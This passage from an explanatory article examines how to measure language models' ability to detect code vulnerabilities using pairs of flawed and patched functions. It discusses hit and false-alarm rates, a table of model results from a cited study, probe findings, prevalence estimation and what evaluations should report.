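That conclusion is slightly too harsh, because random guessing also reversed 24.65% of pairs, far more than GPT-4 did. The share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs equals h − f, since a pair with both versions flagged raises h and f equally. For GPT-4, h was 67.2% and f was 62.6%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 52.3%. GPT-4's pair percentages correspond to 73 correct and 47 reversed pairs out of 564, a difference that chance would rarely produce, so GPT-4 could tell the versions apart slightly.

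Cichoń and Dmitruk (September 2026) repeated the test on a larger scale with newer models in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They gave 68 models 1,000 pairs, one function at a time. The table shows five of the models, with hit and false-alarm rates calculated from the published outcomes. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

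| Model | Only the flawed version flagged | Both flagged | Neither flagged | Only the patched version flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | h − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 78.4 | 56.7 | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 71.0 | 55.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 65.0 | 55.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 93.0 | 83.8 | 9.2 |
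| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 51.3 | 44.5 | 6.8 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest hit rate and the highest F1 score of the five, mainly because it flagged nearly everything. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86), but hardly at all with the share of pairs it got right (0.16). For 37 of the 68 models, h − f was too close to zero to rule out chance. *PatchCon* (2026), which trains a detector on such pairs, also criticises the usual metrics for not testing whether a model rates a vulnerable function as riskier than its fixed version.

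Current models can find real flaws despite these scores. Shahriar and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. Cichoń and Dmitruk's models were given only one function, while a model searching a project can read the surrounding code, and some functions are dangerous only because of how other code calls them. The prompt also required the verdict before the explanation, which probably lowered the scores of models that don't reason before answering. Nobody measured how well people do on these pairs.

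More context may help considerably. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a multi-agent system that first writes out how the code should behave and then looks for violations. It solved 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs, whereas the best untrained models given only the function solve about 22% of the pairs in any published set. Scores also depend on the test format. *TREAT* (2025) shows a model both versions together and asks for a label for each, so the model can compare them, and its scores aren't interchangeable with those from tests where the model reviews each version separately.

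Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained linear probes on the models' activations. When the vulnerable and patched versions were similar in length, the typical probe ranked the vulnerable one as riskier in 78% of pairs, far more often than the written verdicts did. The figure fell to 55% when the patch had removed code instead of adding it, which supports the suspicion that such probes partly detect added checks.

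### What follows from a detection score

A detection score that accounts for false alarms can be used to rank models roughly as code reviewers. The seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk compared on all six sets of pairs ranked in broadly the same order on each set, but only three of the 36 comparisons between adjacent models were statistically clear. The score is even less reliable for ranking models as code writers. KAUGE reports positive but weak correlations between security knowledge and secure code. The small open model Qwen3-8B is level with GPT-5.2 on h − f, but that is no reason to expect it to write equally secure code.

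The hit rate also limits how many vulnerable programs one round of self-review can fix. In the loop equation, even perfect repairs leave v(1 − h) of the programs vulnerable, because the model doesn't edit code it has passed. For the reviewer in the table, that is eight programs in 100. This limit is realistic only if h is measured on the model's own code, reviewed in the same kind of session. Khullar and colleagues warn that testing a model on fixed examples it didn't write can make it look like a better judge of its own work than it is.

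A detection score doesn't measure how often a model writes vulnerable code under a neutral prompt, because neither h nor f depends on v. But we can estimate v indirectly from the share of programs that a reviewer flags. That share is vh + (1 − v)f, so v = (flagged share − f)/(h − f). Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the table, the reviewer flags 50 of 100 programs, and (0.50 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) gives the correct 40%.

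With f = 0.75, the reviewer would flag 77 of 100 programs, and the formula would again give 40%. But if chance raised the count to 79, the estimate would rise to 80%. The method therefore needs a reviewer that is good at telling safe code from vulnerable code. It also needs h and f to be measured on the kind of code under review, since they don't transfer reliably from one kind to another, as GPT-4o's results in CoV-Eval showed.

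A detection score on finished programs is also poor evidence of what a model recognises while writing. *SecCodePRM* (2026) tested how well models detect vulnerabilities in unfinished code and found that general-purpose models did poorly. Even GPT-OSS-120B, one of the larger models, missed many of the vulnerable snippets.

A clean review also does not show that a particular program is safe. In the table, eight of the 50 programs that passed the review (16%) were vulnerable. That share depends on v as well as the reviewer, so it would be higher for a model that writes more flaws.

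### What a study should report

Researchers need to decide in advance how to treat answers without a clear verdict. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's samples, but with a limit of 32,768 it always gave one. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) counts a pair as told apart only if the model gives a valid and correct answer for every function in it.

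A reader can judge a claim about the gap if the study gives:

- the writing prompt, the number of tasks and samples, and the share of programs that worked
- the source of the labels, with a manual check of some apparent false alarms
- all four cells of the table, along with v, h and f
- the exact review question, and whether it named a weakness
- whether the review took place in a fresh session, and who wrote the code
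- the hit and false-alarm rates for any flag and for the right flaw
- the number of unclear answers and how the researchers counted them
- intervals that treat each task, not each program, as the independent unit
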